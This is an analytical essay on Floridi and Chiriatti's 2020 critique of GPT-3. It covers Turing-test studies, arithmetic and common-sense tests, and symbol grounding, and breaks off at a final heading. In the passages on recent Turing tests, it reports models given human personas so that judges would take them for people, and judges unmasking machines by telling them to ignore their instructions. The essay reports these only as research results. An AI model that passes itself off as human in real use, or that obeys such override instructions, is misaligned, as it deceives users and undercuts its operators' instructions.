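# Floridi and Chiriatti on GPT-3, and Floridi's 2020 forecast of an AI winter

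## The two papers and the idea of questions that reveal who is answering

In 2020 the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi, then at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in London, published two short papers on what artificial intelligence (AI) could and could not do. Floridi (2020) argued in *AI and Its New Winter* that an AI winter was coming, a period when investment and public interest in AI fall sharply after inflated expectations. The three-page "editor letter" went online in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* on 29 February 2020.

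Floridi wrote the second paper, *GPT-3: Its Nature, Scope, Limits, and Consequences*, with Massimo Chiriatti of IBM Italy. It is a fourteen-page commentary on a new program from the American company OpenAI, published in *Minds and Machines* in November. Floridi and Chiriatti (2020) claimed that the program writes excellent text without understanding any of it, and that only "uninformed science fiction" could take it for the beginning of general AI. Their picture of general AI comes from films, and they mean a machine that understands, not just one that performs many tasks well.

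GPT-3 is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced it, gives its size as 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A user types a prompt, which can be any text. GPT-3 computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the computation again on the longer text. Nothing in this loop marks the prompt as a question from somebody else. OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 as a chat assistant, so it might follow a question with an answer, another question, or the next line of a short story. A user who wanted a particular task done had to put the instruction in the prompt, often with worked examples (Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100).

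### Reversible and irreversible questions

Floridi and Chiriatti begin with the example of a lawn mowed either by Ambrogio, a real robotic lawnmower, or by a person called Alice. The two differ in body, inner workings and behaviour, yet nobody can infer "with full certainty" from the grass which of them mowed it.

Floridi and Chiriatti take the terms "reversible" and "irreversible" from computing. A NOT gate is reversible because it turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, so anyone who sees the output can work out the input. An exclusive-or (XOR) gate, which takes two inputs and gives 1 when they differ, is irreversible. An output of 1 may come from 0 and 1 or from 1 and 0, and no one can tell which from the output alone. Floridi and Chiriatti apply the distinction to questions by treating the question as the process and the answer as the output. A question is reversible if its answer lets one infer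 whether a human or a machine gave it, and irreversible otherwise.

Floridi and Chiriatti then sort questions by kind. Mathematical questions (what is 2 + 2?), factual ones (what is the capital of France?) and yes-or-no ones (do you like ice cream?) are all irreversible, meaning that the answers don't reveal their source, "not even if the answers are wrong". Semantic questions (how many feet fit in a shoe? what can you do with a shoe?) require a grasp of meaning and context, and perhaps some experience of life. Answers to these may reveal their source, "at least until now", a qualification the two call essential. They held that no system available in 2020 could answer semantic questions in a way that hid its nature, but they did not rule out that one eventually would, because people keep adapting the world to what computers do well.

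The idea grew out of Floridi's experience as a judge. *Turing's Imitation Game* (Floridi, Taddeo and Turilli, 2009) evaluated the 2008 round of the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for chat programs. Floridi opened one conversation by asking whose hand he would be holding if the two of them shook hands. A couple of questions were usually enough to spot the machine. In 2014 some people announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing Test. Floridi had been a judge there too, and he blamed the result on bad questioning. A BBC journalist had asked whether the other party believed in God and liked ice cream, which a machine can get through by answering at random.

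### The Turing Test as a test in one direction

Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950. In its usual modern form, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and must say which is the person. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of programs that imitate particular individuals, points out that these figures belong to a separate prediction, though writers often take them for the test's pass mark. Floridi and Chiriatti also treat them as a forecast, and say it failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* supports their view for the twentieth century, reporting that judges easily detected the programs entered for the Loebner Prize with questions that were not very subtle.

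Spelled out, the argument that Floridi and Chiriatti build on the test runs like this:

1. Whatever is intelligent can cope with questions that take a grasp of meaning and context.
2. So a machine that such questions expose is not intelligent.
3. Very different processes can produce the same result, as Ambrogio and Alice do on the lawn.
4. So a machine whose answers nobody can tell from a person's may still work quite differently from a person, and may understand nothing.

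The test is therefore, in Floridi and Chiriatti's words, "necessary but insufficient": a machine that fails it is not intelligent, but one that passes may not be either. The argument relies heavily on the first premise, which they do not defend. The third premise is hard to deny, and it fits Floridi's wider thesis that AI acts successfully without intelligence.

### From two classes to a probability

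C. J. Blunt's reply to the commentary, *Imitating Imitation* (2021), criticizes the notion of reversibility itself. Blunt objects that no inference from observation ever meets the standard of "full certainty". If reversibility requires that standard, only logical and mathematical operations are reversible, and the notion is useless for conversations.

Blunt's other, more fundamental objection is that inferring a human author from a good answer requires an answer that a machine without understanding could not have given, and Floridi and Chiriatti never say what that answer would be. Blunt got the seemingly obvious reply to the question about feet in a shoe, "One", from GPT-2, GPT-3's much weaker predecessor. The prompt first gave two other questions, about cats in a car and giraffes perturbing a lion, each with the answer "One". Left running, GPT-2 also gave "One" for the number of months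 in a year. A suitable prompt can elicit almost any answer, so no single answer proves understanding.

This seems right about good answers. It is less effective against the inference Floridi and Chiriatti mostly rely on, that a bad answer comes from a machine. Blunt accepts a weaker version of that inference: a reply of "Seven" to the shoe question would raise the suspicion that the other party is either a machine or joking. But that is a judgement of likelihood, and it doesn't require dividing questions into reversible and irreversible ones.

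Adam Sobieszek and Tadeusz Price worked out the likelihoods in 2022, borrowing from psychometrics, the theory of how questionnaires measure hidden traits. The hidden trait here is being human. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the respondent is human after a given answer depends on how often humans give that answer, how often machines give it, and what the judge believed beforehand. If the judge starts from even odds, the prior beliefs cancel out:

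P(human | answer) = P(answer | human) / [P(answer | human) + P(answer | machine)]

If both sources give an answer equally often, the probability stays at one half. The judge learns more when the two frequencies are further apart.

Wrong answers to arithmetic questions can reveal their source, contrary to what Floridi and Chiriatti wrote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge asks for 100,000 minus 40,000. Of 100 people, 95 say 60,000 and one says 50,000, while a weak language model says 60,000 half the time and 50,000 a quarter of the time. If a human and the machine were equally likely to be answering, the answer 50,000 leaves a probability of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.25), or about 4 per cent, that the source is human, and the judge can be fairly sure of having found the machine. The right answer is also evidence, since it raises the probability of a human to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50), or about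 66 per cent. People make arithmetic mistakes too, but different ones, and a row of zeros that causes a language model to make errors makes the sum easier for a person.

Trivia can also expose a machine, because the machine may answer it correctly far more often than people do. If two people in 100 (again an invented figure) can name some forgotten minister and the model can do so 80 times in 100, a correct answer has about a 2 per cent chance of having come from a human. Yes-or-no questions are informative too. Sobieszek and Price recall Salvador Dalí's 1957 appearance on the American TV show *What's My Line?*, when he said yes to so many questions that a blindfolded panellist wondered aloud whether he was a human being.

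The formula also accounts for Blunt's trick with the prompt. Coaching a model to answer "One" makes machines give that answer more often, so it loses its value as evidence. Reversibility therefore depends on the question, the people, the model and the model's instructions, and it has to be measured again when any of them changes.

### How language models have done since

The gap between human and machine conversation has narrowed considerably in controlled tests. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public online game in which a judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. GPT-3.5, a successor of GPT-3, passed in 20 per cent of games, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed in 22 per cent. GPT-4 with its best prompt passed in 49.7 per cent, while judges accepted real people as human only 66 per cent of the time.

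Jones and Bergen (2026) used a stricter design in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, which first circulated in 2025. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then decided which one was human. One of the two is always a machine, so the even odds in the formula hold by design. The participants, 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from the online recruitment service Prolific, played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Some models received only a bare instruction to convince the judge and background information about the game. Others were also given the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 205 new participants, who played 396 games of fifteen minutes each. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took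 the machine for the human.

| Machine | Instructions | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | bare | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | bare | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | fixed rules | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | bare | 21% | – |

A machine passed if judges did no better than chance at picking the human. Judges who guessed blindly would produce the same result, so the test included ELIZA as a check. The judges recognised ELIZA as a machine, which showed they were paying attention. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they picked the real person, and more often than chance would explain. Undergraduates could ask about current slang or places to eat on campus, and they judged somewhat better than the Prolific group, but they still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student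 in 69 per cent of games.

Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Questions about the weather or human experience were among the least effective, though they are close to what Floridi and Chiriatti had in mind when they wrote of experience of meaning and context. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because the training text is full of people describing what love or wind on the face feels like. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the model to ignore its instructions. They also did well when they took ignorance as a sign of humanity, as one would expect from Sobieszek and Price's point about trivia. Floridi's method needs a judge who knows what to ask, but these were lay judges, and few of them set out to catch a machine with questions like the one about the shoe.

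Judges still seem unable to identify the machine reliably when they have more time and use another language. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 and no time limit; games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They had expected the model to fail. In 36 games the final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The sample is small enough that judges may have a modest edge, and the researchers had told the model to match the length of the human's answers. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges and were right in two of them. Questions about the body and the physical surroundings gave no advantage either way, though judges relied on them in only 14 exchanges. Segersven and Henttonen also report an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model produced the right slang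 and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear. Judges who share a demanding practice may therefore still be able to identify a machine by asking about experience.

The most direct evidence on the semantic question itself comes from *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026). The study used short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, each followed by a question about what a character thinks or is doing. People earned full marks on 295 of 400 answers, and GPT-4 on 119 of 120. By the formula, a correct answer is slightly more likely to come from GPT-4 (it has a 43 per cent chance of being human), and a faulty one is almost certainly human (97 per cent). Floridi and Chiriatti expected the reverse. GPT-5 got all 120 right.

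Zhao and colleagues then paired correct human answers with correct machine answers and asked 3,824 people to tell them apart, one judgement each. People did worse against GPT-5 than against GPT-4, partly because they kept relying on length after it had stopped being a clue. Yet a simple statistical classifier using features such as punctuation, typing errors and redundancy identified the source with 98 per cent accuracy for GPT-4 and 92.5 per cent for GPT-5, and GPT-5 also judged better than the people did. Nobody had told the models to sound human, so a persona prompt might well remove some of these traces. Speech leaves more of these traces, and in *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogue, human judges were right about 73 per cent of the time.

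An answer with faultless content can thus still be reversible, because its style and voice can reveal who wrote it. The claim that questions about meaning are the ones that expose a machine no longer holds, at least for ordinary judges and questions of this kind. Floridi and Chiriatti limited that claim to the systems of 2020 with the words "until now", so the later results do not contradict it.

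The first half of their one-way logic, that failing the test disqualifies a machine from being intelligent, holds up less well. The same GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games with the persona and 36 per cent without it. By that logic, a paragraph about slang and shyness was enough to lift the disqualification, and the real people whom judges rejected in a third of the 2023 games would be disqualified too. Floridi and Chiriatti could reply that only failure on semantic questions counts, not merely sounding like a chatbot. That is sensible, but it abandons the Turing Test as a whole for one kind of question within it.

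Even a convincing pass on the Turing test would not refute the other half of Floridi and Chiriatti's claim, because they had already said that passing would not show intelligence. Turing disagreed. As Jones and Bergen summarise him, if people cannot tell the human and the machine apart, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. Floridi and Chiriatti's lawn example answers this argument, since people know that Ambrogio differs from Alice because they can look at who or what is mowing as well as at the grass.

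## The three tests: arithmetic, meaning and ethics

Floridi and Chiriatti used their early access to GPT-3 to give it three tests: some arithmetic, a question about shoes and a question about black people. In their view GPT-3 did badly on all three. They added that OpenAI had not designed it to pass them, and concluded that it is about as intelligent as "an old typewriter".

### Arithmetic

Asked to "solve for x: x + 4 = 10", GPT-3 answered 6. But for x + 40000 = 100000, it answered 50000 instead of 60000. Floridi and Chiriatti attributed the mistake to GPT-3's reliance on statistical patterns, and advised anyone tempted to use it for arithmetic to use their phone's calculator.

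That was good advice, and OpenAI had already published figures that supported it. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random examples of each, and counted only exact answers as correct. The table shows most of their results, as reprinted in *A survey on GPT-3* (2022).

| Problem | Correct, no worked examples in the prompt | Correct, with worked examples |
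|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 58.0% | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 80.4% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 48.3% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| Four-digit subtraction | 7.5% | 26.8% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.65% | 9.3% |
| Five-digit subtraction | 0.8% | 9.9% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 29.2% |

Floridi and Chiriatti describe a request without worked examples, so the first column of figures is the relevant one. Under that condition, GPT-3 got fewer than 1% of five-digit problems right, partly because its fixed vocabulary splits long numbers in unpredictable places, as the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) explains. GPT-3 could still add some large numbers that often appear in text, such as 12345678 and 87654321, which fits Floridi and Chiriatti's point about statistical patterns.

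Blunt was more interested in the three-digit results. Nobody had programmed GPT-3 to add, and its training text could not have listed every three-digit sum. Brown and colleagues searched that text for their own three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and two of the 2,000 subtractions. The wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which is an error of calculation rather than memory. A smaller version with 13 billion parameters solved only about half of the two-digit problems and under 10 per cent of every other kind. In *Imitating Imitation*, Blunt takes these results to suggest that GPT-3 had formed a small "embedded mathematical model" during training, which smaller models lacked. Floridi and Chiriatti had written that GPT-3 "does not do what it is not supposed to do". Blunt replies that if arithmetic was never part of the design, GPT-3 did do something it was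 not supposed to do.

Blunt also connects the jump to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of recalcitrance, the effort needed to make a system more intelligent. If simply enlarging a model brings new skills, recalcitrance may be low, and a rapid rise to superhuman AI becomes more likely. Blunt says that three-digit sums are nowhere near enough evidence for this and offer only a "glimmer of possibility". The scoring is another reason for caution, because a steady improvement can look like a sudden leap when only perfect answers count. If a model gets each digit right 45 per cent of the time, independently, it gets a three-digit answer right about 9 per cent of the time. At 93 per cent per digit, it gets about 80 per cent of answers right.

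The failure on larger numbers proved easy to fix. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) reported that further training on 1,000 examples raised the largest GPT-3 model's addition score from 2 per cent to as much as 99.5 per cent, depending on how the examples laid out the sum. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) reported good results on four- and five-digit problems even with GPT-2, which was trained to break numbers into digits first, though multiplication remained hard.

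Later models learned to add without special training, and researchers have looked inside them to see how. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate pathways for different digit positions in four open models that scored at least 98.5 per cent on simple addition and subtraction. Blunt had guessed at roughly this kind of internal mechanism. But the pathways may not amount to a general method, since *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) found that a small Gemma model had not learned general rules for addition.

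Language models have since moved from sums to research mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

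Nobody can read 17 million lines, so the checks matter. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several independently written programs rechecked the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also reports a check of all 175,187 files that found no errors. According to the Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium problems, two months earlier, with the results written in Lean.

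Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the Riemann proof took months of work, with an expert repeatedly guiding Claude. By contrast, the several hundred mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 came mostly from single prompts. Floridi and Chiriatti were still right that GPT-3 gets large sums wrong, but their explanation has held up less well. They attributed the errors to GPT-3's reliance on statistical patterns, but Claude also produces text from learned probabilities, after far more training.

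### Meaning

For the second test, Floridi and Chiriatti typed "tell me how many feet fit in a shoe?" GPT-3 wrote a short scene in which a boy says he doesn't know and a man tells him the answer is ten. The boy asks how many inches are in a yard, and the man says ten again. The boy then wonders why the man asked about the shoe. Floridi and Chiriatti dismissed this as "irrelevant bits of language" from a program with no grasp of the request.

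Blunt noticed that the printed prompt ends with an unmatched closing quotation mark. On the web, such a line usually comes from a story or an interview, so a program that continues text will tend to produce more dialogue. Blunt gave the same prompt to GPT-2 and got a muddled scene in a shoe shop, then another snatch of conversation. Without the stray mark, GPT-2 produced what looked like the openings of blog posts. When Blunt put "Question:" before the words and "Answer:" after them, GPT-2 produced "One", with the remark attributed to the journalist H. L. Mencken. Blunt also doubts that "one" is the only good answer, because Blunt's cat can get all four feet into a shoe, and points out that Floridi and Chiriatti collected no human answers for comparison.

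Sobieszek and Price repeated the test on GPT-3 itself and looked at the probabilities of different continuations. The text became irrelevant when the prompt was only the question, but "one" became the most likely continuation when the prompt set up a question to be answered. They compare using the bare question to a psychologist searching the internet for her question and recording the words that follow it as her subject's reply.

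Floridi and Chiriatti have a good answer to this. People asked about feet and shoes without warning know they are expected to answer, and a system that needs coaching before it answers does not reliably grasp what is asked. Blunt concedes much of this. GPT-3 often mixed up the questioner and the answerer, and it failed as a chatbot when the blogger Kevin Lacker tried it in July 2020. Asked how many bonks are in a quoit, it answered three. It also named the New York Yankees as winners of the 2023 World Series, which was still three years away. GPT-3 often used replies such as "That doesn't make sense" appropriately when the prompt included examples of them, but including those examples is also a form of coaching.

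Some prompts reveal more of the answer than others, though. Blunt's prompt from the previous section supplied it, since every answer in the prompt was "One". The labels "Question" and "Answer" only indicate what sort of text should follow and contain nothing about feet, so the word "one" had to come from what the model had learned. GPT-3 had learned something about shoes but often failed to use it when asked. Such failures are enough to expose a machine in conversation, but they are weak evidence for Floridi and Chiriatti's stronger claim that GPT-3 had no understanding of meaning or context at all.

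Other researchers had tried to build a test of meaning that did not depend on a judge's choice of question. Floridi and Chiriatti cite the best-known one, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in a footnote. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it around 2010 and published an expanded account with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so guessing scores 50 per cent. People find the sentences easy, and the designers assumed that a machine would need common sense to match them.

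Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that no system did much better than chance at a contest in 2016. In May 2019 a language model with extra training on similar problems reached 72.5 per cent, and by November another had reached 90.1 per cent. Language models had therefore already beaten the challenge when Floridi and Chiriatti cited it. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 itself scored 88.3 per cent without any worked examples, but only 70.2 per cent on WinoGrande, a larger and harder set on which people score 94 per cent.

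Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped to create the challenge, did not think its defeat showed that machines had common sense. With Kocijan and colleagues, they concluded that they had been wrong to assume that a machine must resolve pronouns the way people do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of puzzle without solving the problem of understanding. Davis and his colleagues' conclusion is close to Floridi and Chiriatti's argument about the lawn, but it also counts against using semantic questions to establish what a machine understands.

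Wording still affected the scores of later models. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, rephrased the WinoGrande sentences so that the missing word came at the end. Every model did worse. The largest Llama 2 fell from 78 to 70 per cent, and the largest Gemma 2 from 66 to 56. Memorised test items explained little of the drop. The new sentences required a different way of scoring, which may account for some of it. The models were also already old by 2025.

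In the closest 2026 equivalent of the shoe question, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four said to walk, which would leave the car at home, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). A stray quotation mark could not explain the mistake, because these chatbots treat a prompt as a request. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes such mistakes to the stated distance, which makes the model more likely to give the usual advice about short trips. Yet by then language models scored close to people on most standard tests of common sense, as *BrainBench* (2026) notes.

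Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes a larger trial in which models had to choose between walking and driving. The tester, the user felix089, reports in the post *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* that 11 of the 53 models were right on a single run and only five were consistently right over ten runs. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. About seven in ten people in a control group of 10,000 were also right, so a wrong answer alone hardly proves that a machine gave it.

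Coaching also made a large difference. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gave the question to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a template for reasoning step by step. With the template alone, the model said to drive in 20 runs out of 20, and then in 100 out of 100, so it could work out the answer. When the template was part of a longer set of instructions for a commercial product, the score fell to six out of 20 in one version and none in another. Floridi and Chiriatti's point about coaching therefore still applied to good models in early 2026, at least for questions with a hidden catch.

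### Ethics

The third prompt was "what do you think about black people?", again with a stray closing quotation mark. GPT-3 continued with a man who says black people are fine but he doesn't want to be around them. An unnamed interviewer asks him about fights and racist slurs, and he sees little wrong with using the slurs. Floridi and Chiriatti say they expected this result, because GPT-3 learns from human texts and so reflects "some of humanity's worst tendencies". They add that GPT-3 regularly seemed to endorse stereotypes in other tests, which they don't print. They write that anyone looking for ethical advice should rely on their own moral compass.

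Blunt counters that GPT-3 was writing a character's speech. The passage reads like a news report or a police record of an interview with a racist man, and such a report can be proper to publish. Blunt agrees that language models can produce vile text without warning, but considers this output a poor example of it. Blunt put the question to GPT-2 without the quotation mark and printed the first four replies unedited. Two were clearly in the voice of a black person, and another was warm praise.

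Blunt is right that the passage doesn't express GPT-3's opinion, but it may still be evidence of bias. The prompt didn't specify a speaker, and GPT-3 produced a racist one. If it did this much more often than the question warrants, or much more often for one group than for another, that would be worth knowing regardless of who was supposed to be speaking. Neither this one passage nor four from a different model can show whether it did.

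Better methods existed at the time, such as WinoBias, which Kocijan and colleagues describe as a 2018 set of 3,160 sentences that adapts the Winograd format to measure gender bias. Each sentence mentions two people by their jobs, such as a farmer and an editor, and uses "he" or "she" to refer to one of them. The pronoun fits the stereotype for the job in half of the sentences and goes against it in the other half. The scores of publicly available programs differed by up to 21.1 points between the two halves. Blunt's objection doesn't apply to this design, because the result depends on comparing many sentences and not on whose views a passage expresses. Floridi and Chiriatti expected gender bias in GPT-3 but did not test for it.

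Floridi and Chiriatti's prompt also does little to test ethical advice, since they asked for an opinion about a group of people. To test advice, they would have needed to describe a situation in which somebody must decide what to do, and then judge the recommendation and the reasons for it.

### One output per test

GPT-3 can give a different continuation each time it runs, so a single output is very weak evidence about the others. A setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses each word. At zero it always takes the most likely word, and at higher values it picks unlikely ones more often. Floridi and Chiriatti do not report the temperature, how many times they ran each prompt or how they chose the outputs they printed. Blunt complains that readers therefore can't tell whether the shoe dialogue was the only reply, the best or the worst. Sobieszek and Price add that GPT-3 has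 50,257 fragments to choose from at every step, so after 18 steps there are more possible texts than atoms in the universe.

One published failure proves that the failure can happen. That is reason enough to warn users, and much of what Floridi and Chiriatti write about the tests is such a warning. But one example doesn't show how often the failure happens. GPT-3 might have answered 50000 once in a hundred runs or ninety-nine times, and readers need something like OpenAI's 2,000 problems per task to know that such errors were typical.

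A failure also cannot establish a limit of the method on its own. Floridi and Chiriatti would need a reason why no other prompt, further training or larger model of the same kind could do better. Their reason is that GPT-3 has "only a syntactic (statistical) capacity to associate words", but they start from this view rather than derive it from the tests. A single success is equally inconclusive. Of the 11 models that got the car wash question right on the first run, six could not do so consistently.

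## Whether success without understanding is intelligence

Floridi and Chiriatti's verdict on GPT-3 depends less on their three tests than on a general thesis about AI, which Floridi calls agency without intelligence. People need intelligence to translate a letter or play good chess, but Floridi and Chiriatti think a machine can do these things without any. In their view, AI is "decoupling the ability to solve a problem effectively" from any need to be intelligent, and GPT-3 is the latest step in that process.

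Floridi and Chiriatti's best illustration uses a sonnet by Dante. They gave GPT-3 the first four lines, and it carried on in Italian. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that nobody could agree that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto out of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing quoted him the following year. GPT-3 shows that a machine can write verse, as Turing had expected, but Floridi and Chiriatti suspect that Jefferson's point still holds, because "it is not what is achieved but how it is achieved that matters".

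This thesis sets no limit on how well machines can perform. Floridi and Chiriatti say that "what computers cannot do" was never a convincing title for any publication on AI (the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had used nearly those words for a book in 1972). They treat how far machines can get without intelligence as an open question about human ingenuity, scientific discoveries and data. They write that GPT-3 is as intelligent, conscious and perceptive as "an old typewriter", but in the same passage they call it extraordinary and say it writes better than many people.

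### The premises

Floridi and Chiriatti do not set their reasoning out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. GPT-3 produces text from statistical associations between words.
2. A program that works only in this way has no grasp of what the words mean.
3. Nothing without a grasp of meaning is intelligent, however good its results.
4. So GPT-3 is not intelligent, and better results from programs of the same kind would not change that.

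The first premise describes how OpenAI built GPT-3, and nobody disputes it. The three tests are relevant only to whether GPT-3 grasped meaning, and they are weak evidence even on that question. No test result could support the third premise, which is about what should count as intelligence.

### Whether statistics can capture meaning

Floridi and Chiriatti write of GPT-3's "syntactic (statistical) capacity" as if the two adjectives meant the same thing. Sobieszek and Price argue that the two differ, relying on a link between prediction and compression. A program that predicts text can also store it compactly, by giving short codes to the words it expects. A word with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and ten bits for 1/1,024. Training a model to predict better is therefore equivalent to training it to compress better.

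GPT-3 cannot store every possible text, so it has to learn regularities. These include grammar, but a model that knew only grammar would predict badly, because grammar gives no reason to prefer "Paris" to "Lyon" after "the capital of France is". Sobieszek and Price point out that GPT-3 also translates the Italian "piccolo" as "small", matches its style to the subject of the prompt, and writes computer code from a description in plain English. These tasks depend on relations between meanings, which GPT-3 learned from text.

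Sobieszek and Price accept that GPT-3 lacks meaning if meaning is defined to require mental states, but they object that this definition no longer helps predict which tasks a model will fail. Their objection seems right, and it matters because Floridi and Chiriatti had used the lack of meaning to explain a failure. Floridi later put the point more carefully in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), an editorial on ChatGPT, where he writes that language models can do statistically "what we do semantically". On this account, a model can use statistics to do what people do by understanding, even though it does not understand.

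Sobieszek and Price argue that GPT-3's real limit is in telling the truth. Training rewards it for a likely continuation, whether or not it is true, and the texts it learns from include novels, jokes and mistakes, so it learns to be plausible. This limit applies to models trained only to continue text. In mathematics, an external checker such as Lean can test whether a proof is correct, but most subjects have no such checker.

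### Borrowed meaning

Floridi gave his fullest defence of the second premise five years after the GPT-3 paper, in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025). The paper addresses the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols come to be about anything, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad formulated in 1990. A dictionary explains words using other words, so somebody who knew none of them could keep looking up words without ever learning what any of them referred to.

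According to Floridi and colleagues, people get out of the circle because they see and touch snow, receive reliable information about it from others, and can be asked to justify what they say about it. Language models do none of this. They learn from text that people have already connected with the world, so they get around the grounding problem without solving it. Floridi and colleagues call this "epistemic parasitism", a phrase they credit to Harnad. They argue that a model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, and that a human reader then turns the model's words back into a claim about Paris.

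They express the relation between model and human knowledge with sets. Let *h* be a person's situation, including what the person knows and wants to find out. *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*) is the set of propositions that an idealised person could draw from reliable texts, and *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) is the set that a reader takes from the model's output. The model is sound in that situation if

*P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*)

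Suppose Alice asks what photosynthesis needs, and the texts list light, carbon dioxide and water. A model that answers "light and carbon dioxide" is sound, though incomplete. If it adds soil, it has hallucinated. A refusal always counts as sound because it contributes the empty set, which is a subset of every set. The definition also covers Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers that the airline then had to honour.

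The formalism describes errors clearly, but it cannot show that models lack grounding. Floridi and colleagues assume this philosophical claim when they draw an arrow for experience from people to the world and no such arrow from the model. They also list six possible sources of error: the splitting of text into fragments, the choice of training data, the training itself, an ambiguous prompt, the random choice of words, and the reader's interpretation. The shoe dialogue could easily be a case of an ambiguous prompt. Floridi and colleagues hold that missing grounding makes such failures inevitable, but a wrong answer alone doesn't show which of these causes produced it.

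New discoveries are also a problem for the definition. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not in any text that a person could have consulted. If the idealised person can work out whatever follows from existing mathematics, *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*) includes the proof, but it also includes every theorem anyone could ever prove, so it is no longer a record of what people have found out. If the person is less idealised than that, a correct new proof counts as a hallucination. Floridi and colleagues allow that a hallucination in their sense may be true. Their position is consistent, but it makes the definition a poor guide to what models achieve in research.

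Other philosophers and scientists think models may acquire some grounding of their own. Floridi and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment by Wu and others on models trained on words together with descriptions or images of scenes. A matching scene helped the models predict the right word more than the co-occurrence of words would explain. The experimenters traced the effect to particular components in the middle layers, and performance fell when they disabled some of these components. Floridi and colleagues reply that an image file is another representation, so the models have only linked two sets of representations. They make the same argument about robots, which process data from sensors.

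This reply risks applying to people too, since human vision also begins with signals from the eye, and nobody concludes that people never get beyond signals. Floridi and colleagues think robots lack experience, in the sense of living through an encounter with the world and not just registering it. That may well be the important difference, but the argument then depends on a view about consciousness, and better sensors or a longer history of acting in the world would not be enough to answer it. Floridi and colleagues leave open whether a future machine with a much richer bodily connection to its surroundings could count as grounded.

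The argument that understanding requires experience is also stronger for some words than for others. Fully understanding "cold" or "grasp" seems to require a body, but the argument is weaker for "prime number", which refers to something no one can touch. Floridi and colleagues cite the philosopher Guy Dove, who argues that people also learn much of what they know from language alone, though this learning builds on bodily experience that models lack. It is unclear how much of mathematics depends on such experience.

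### Whether intelligence requires understanding

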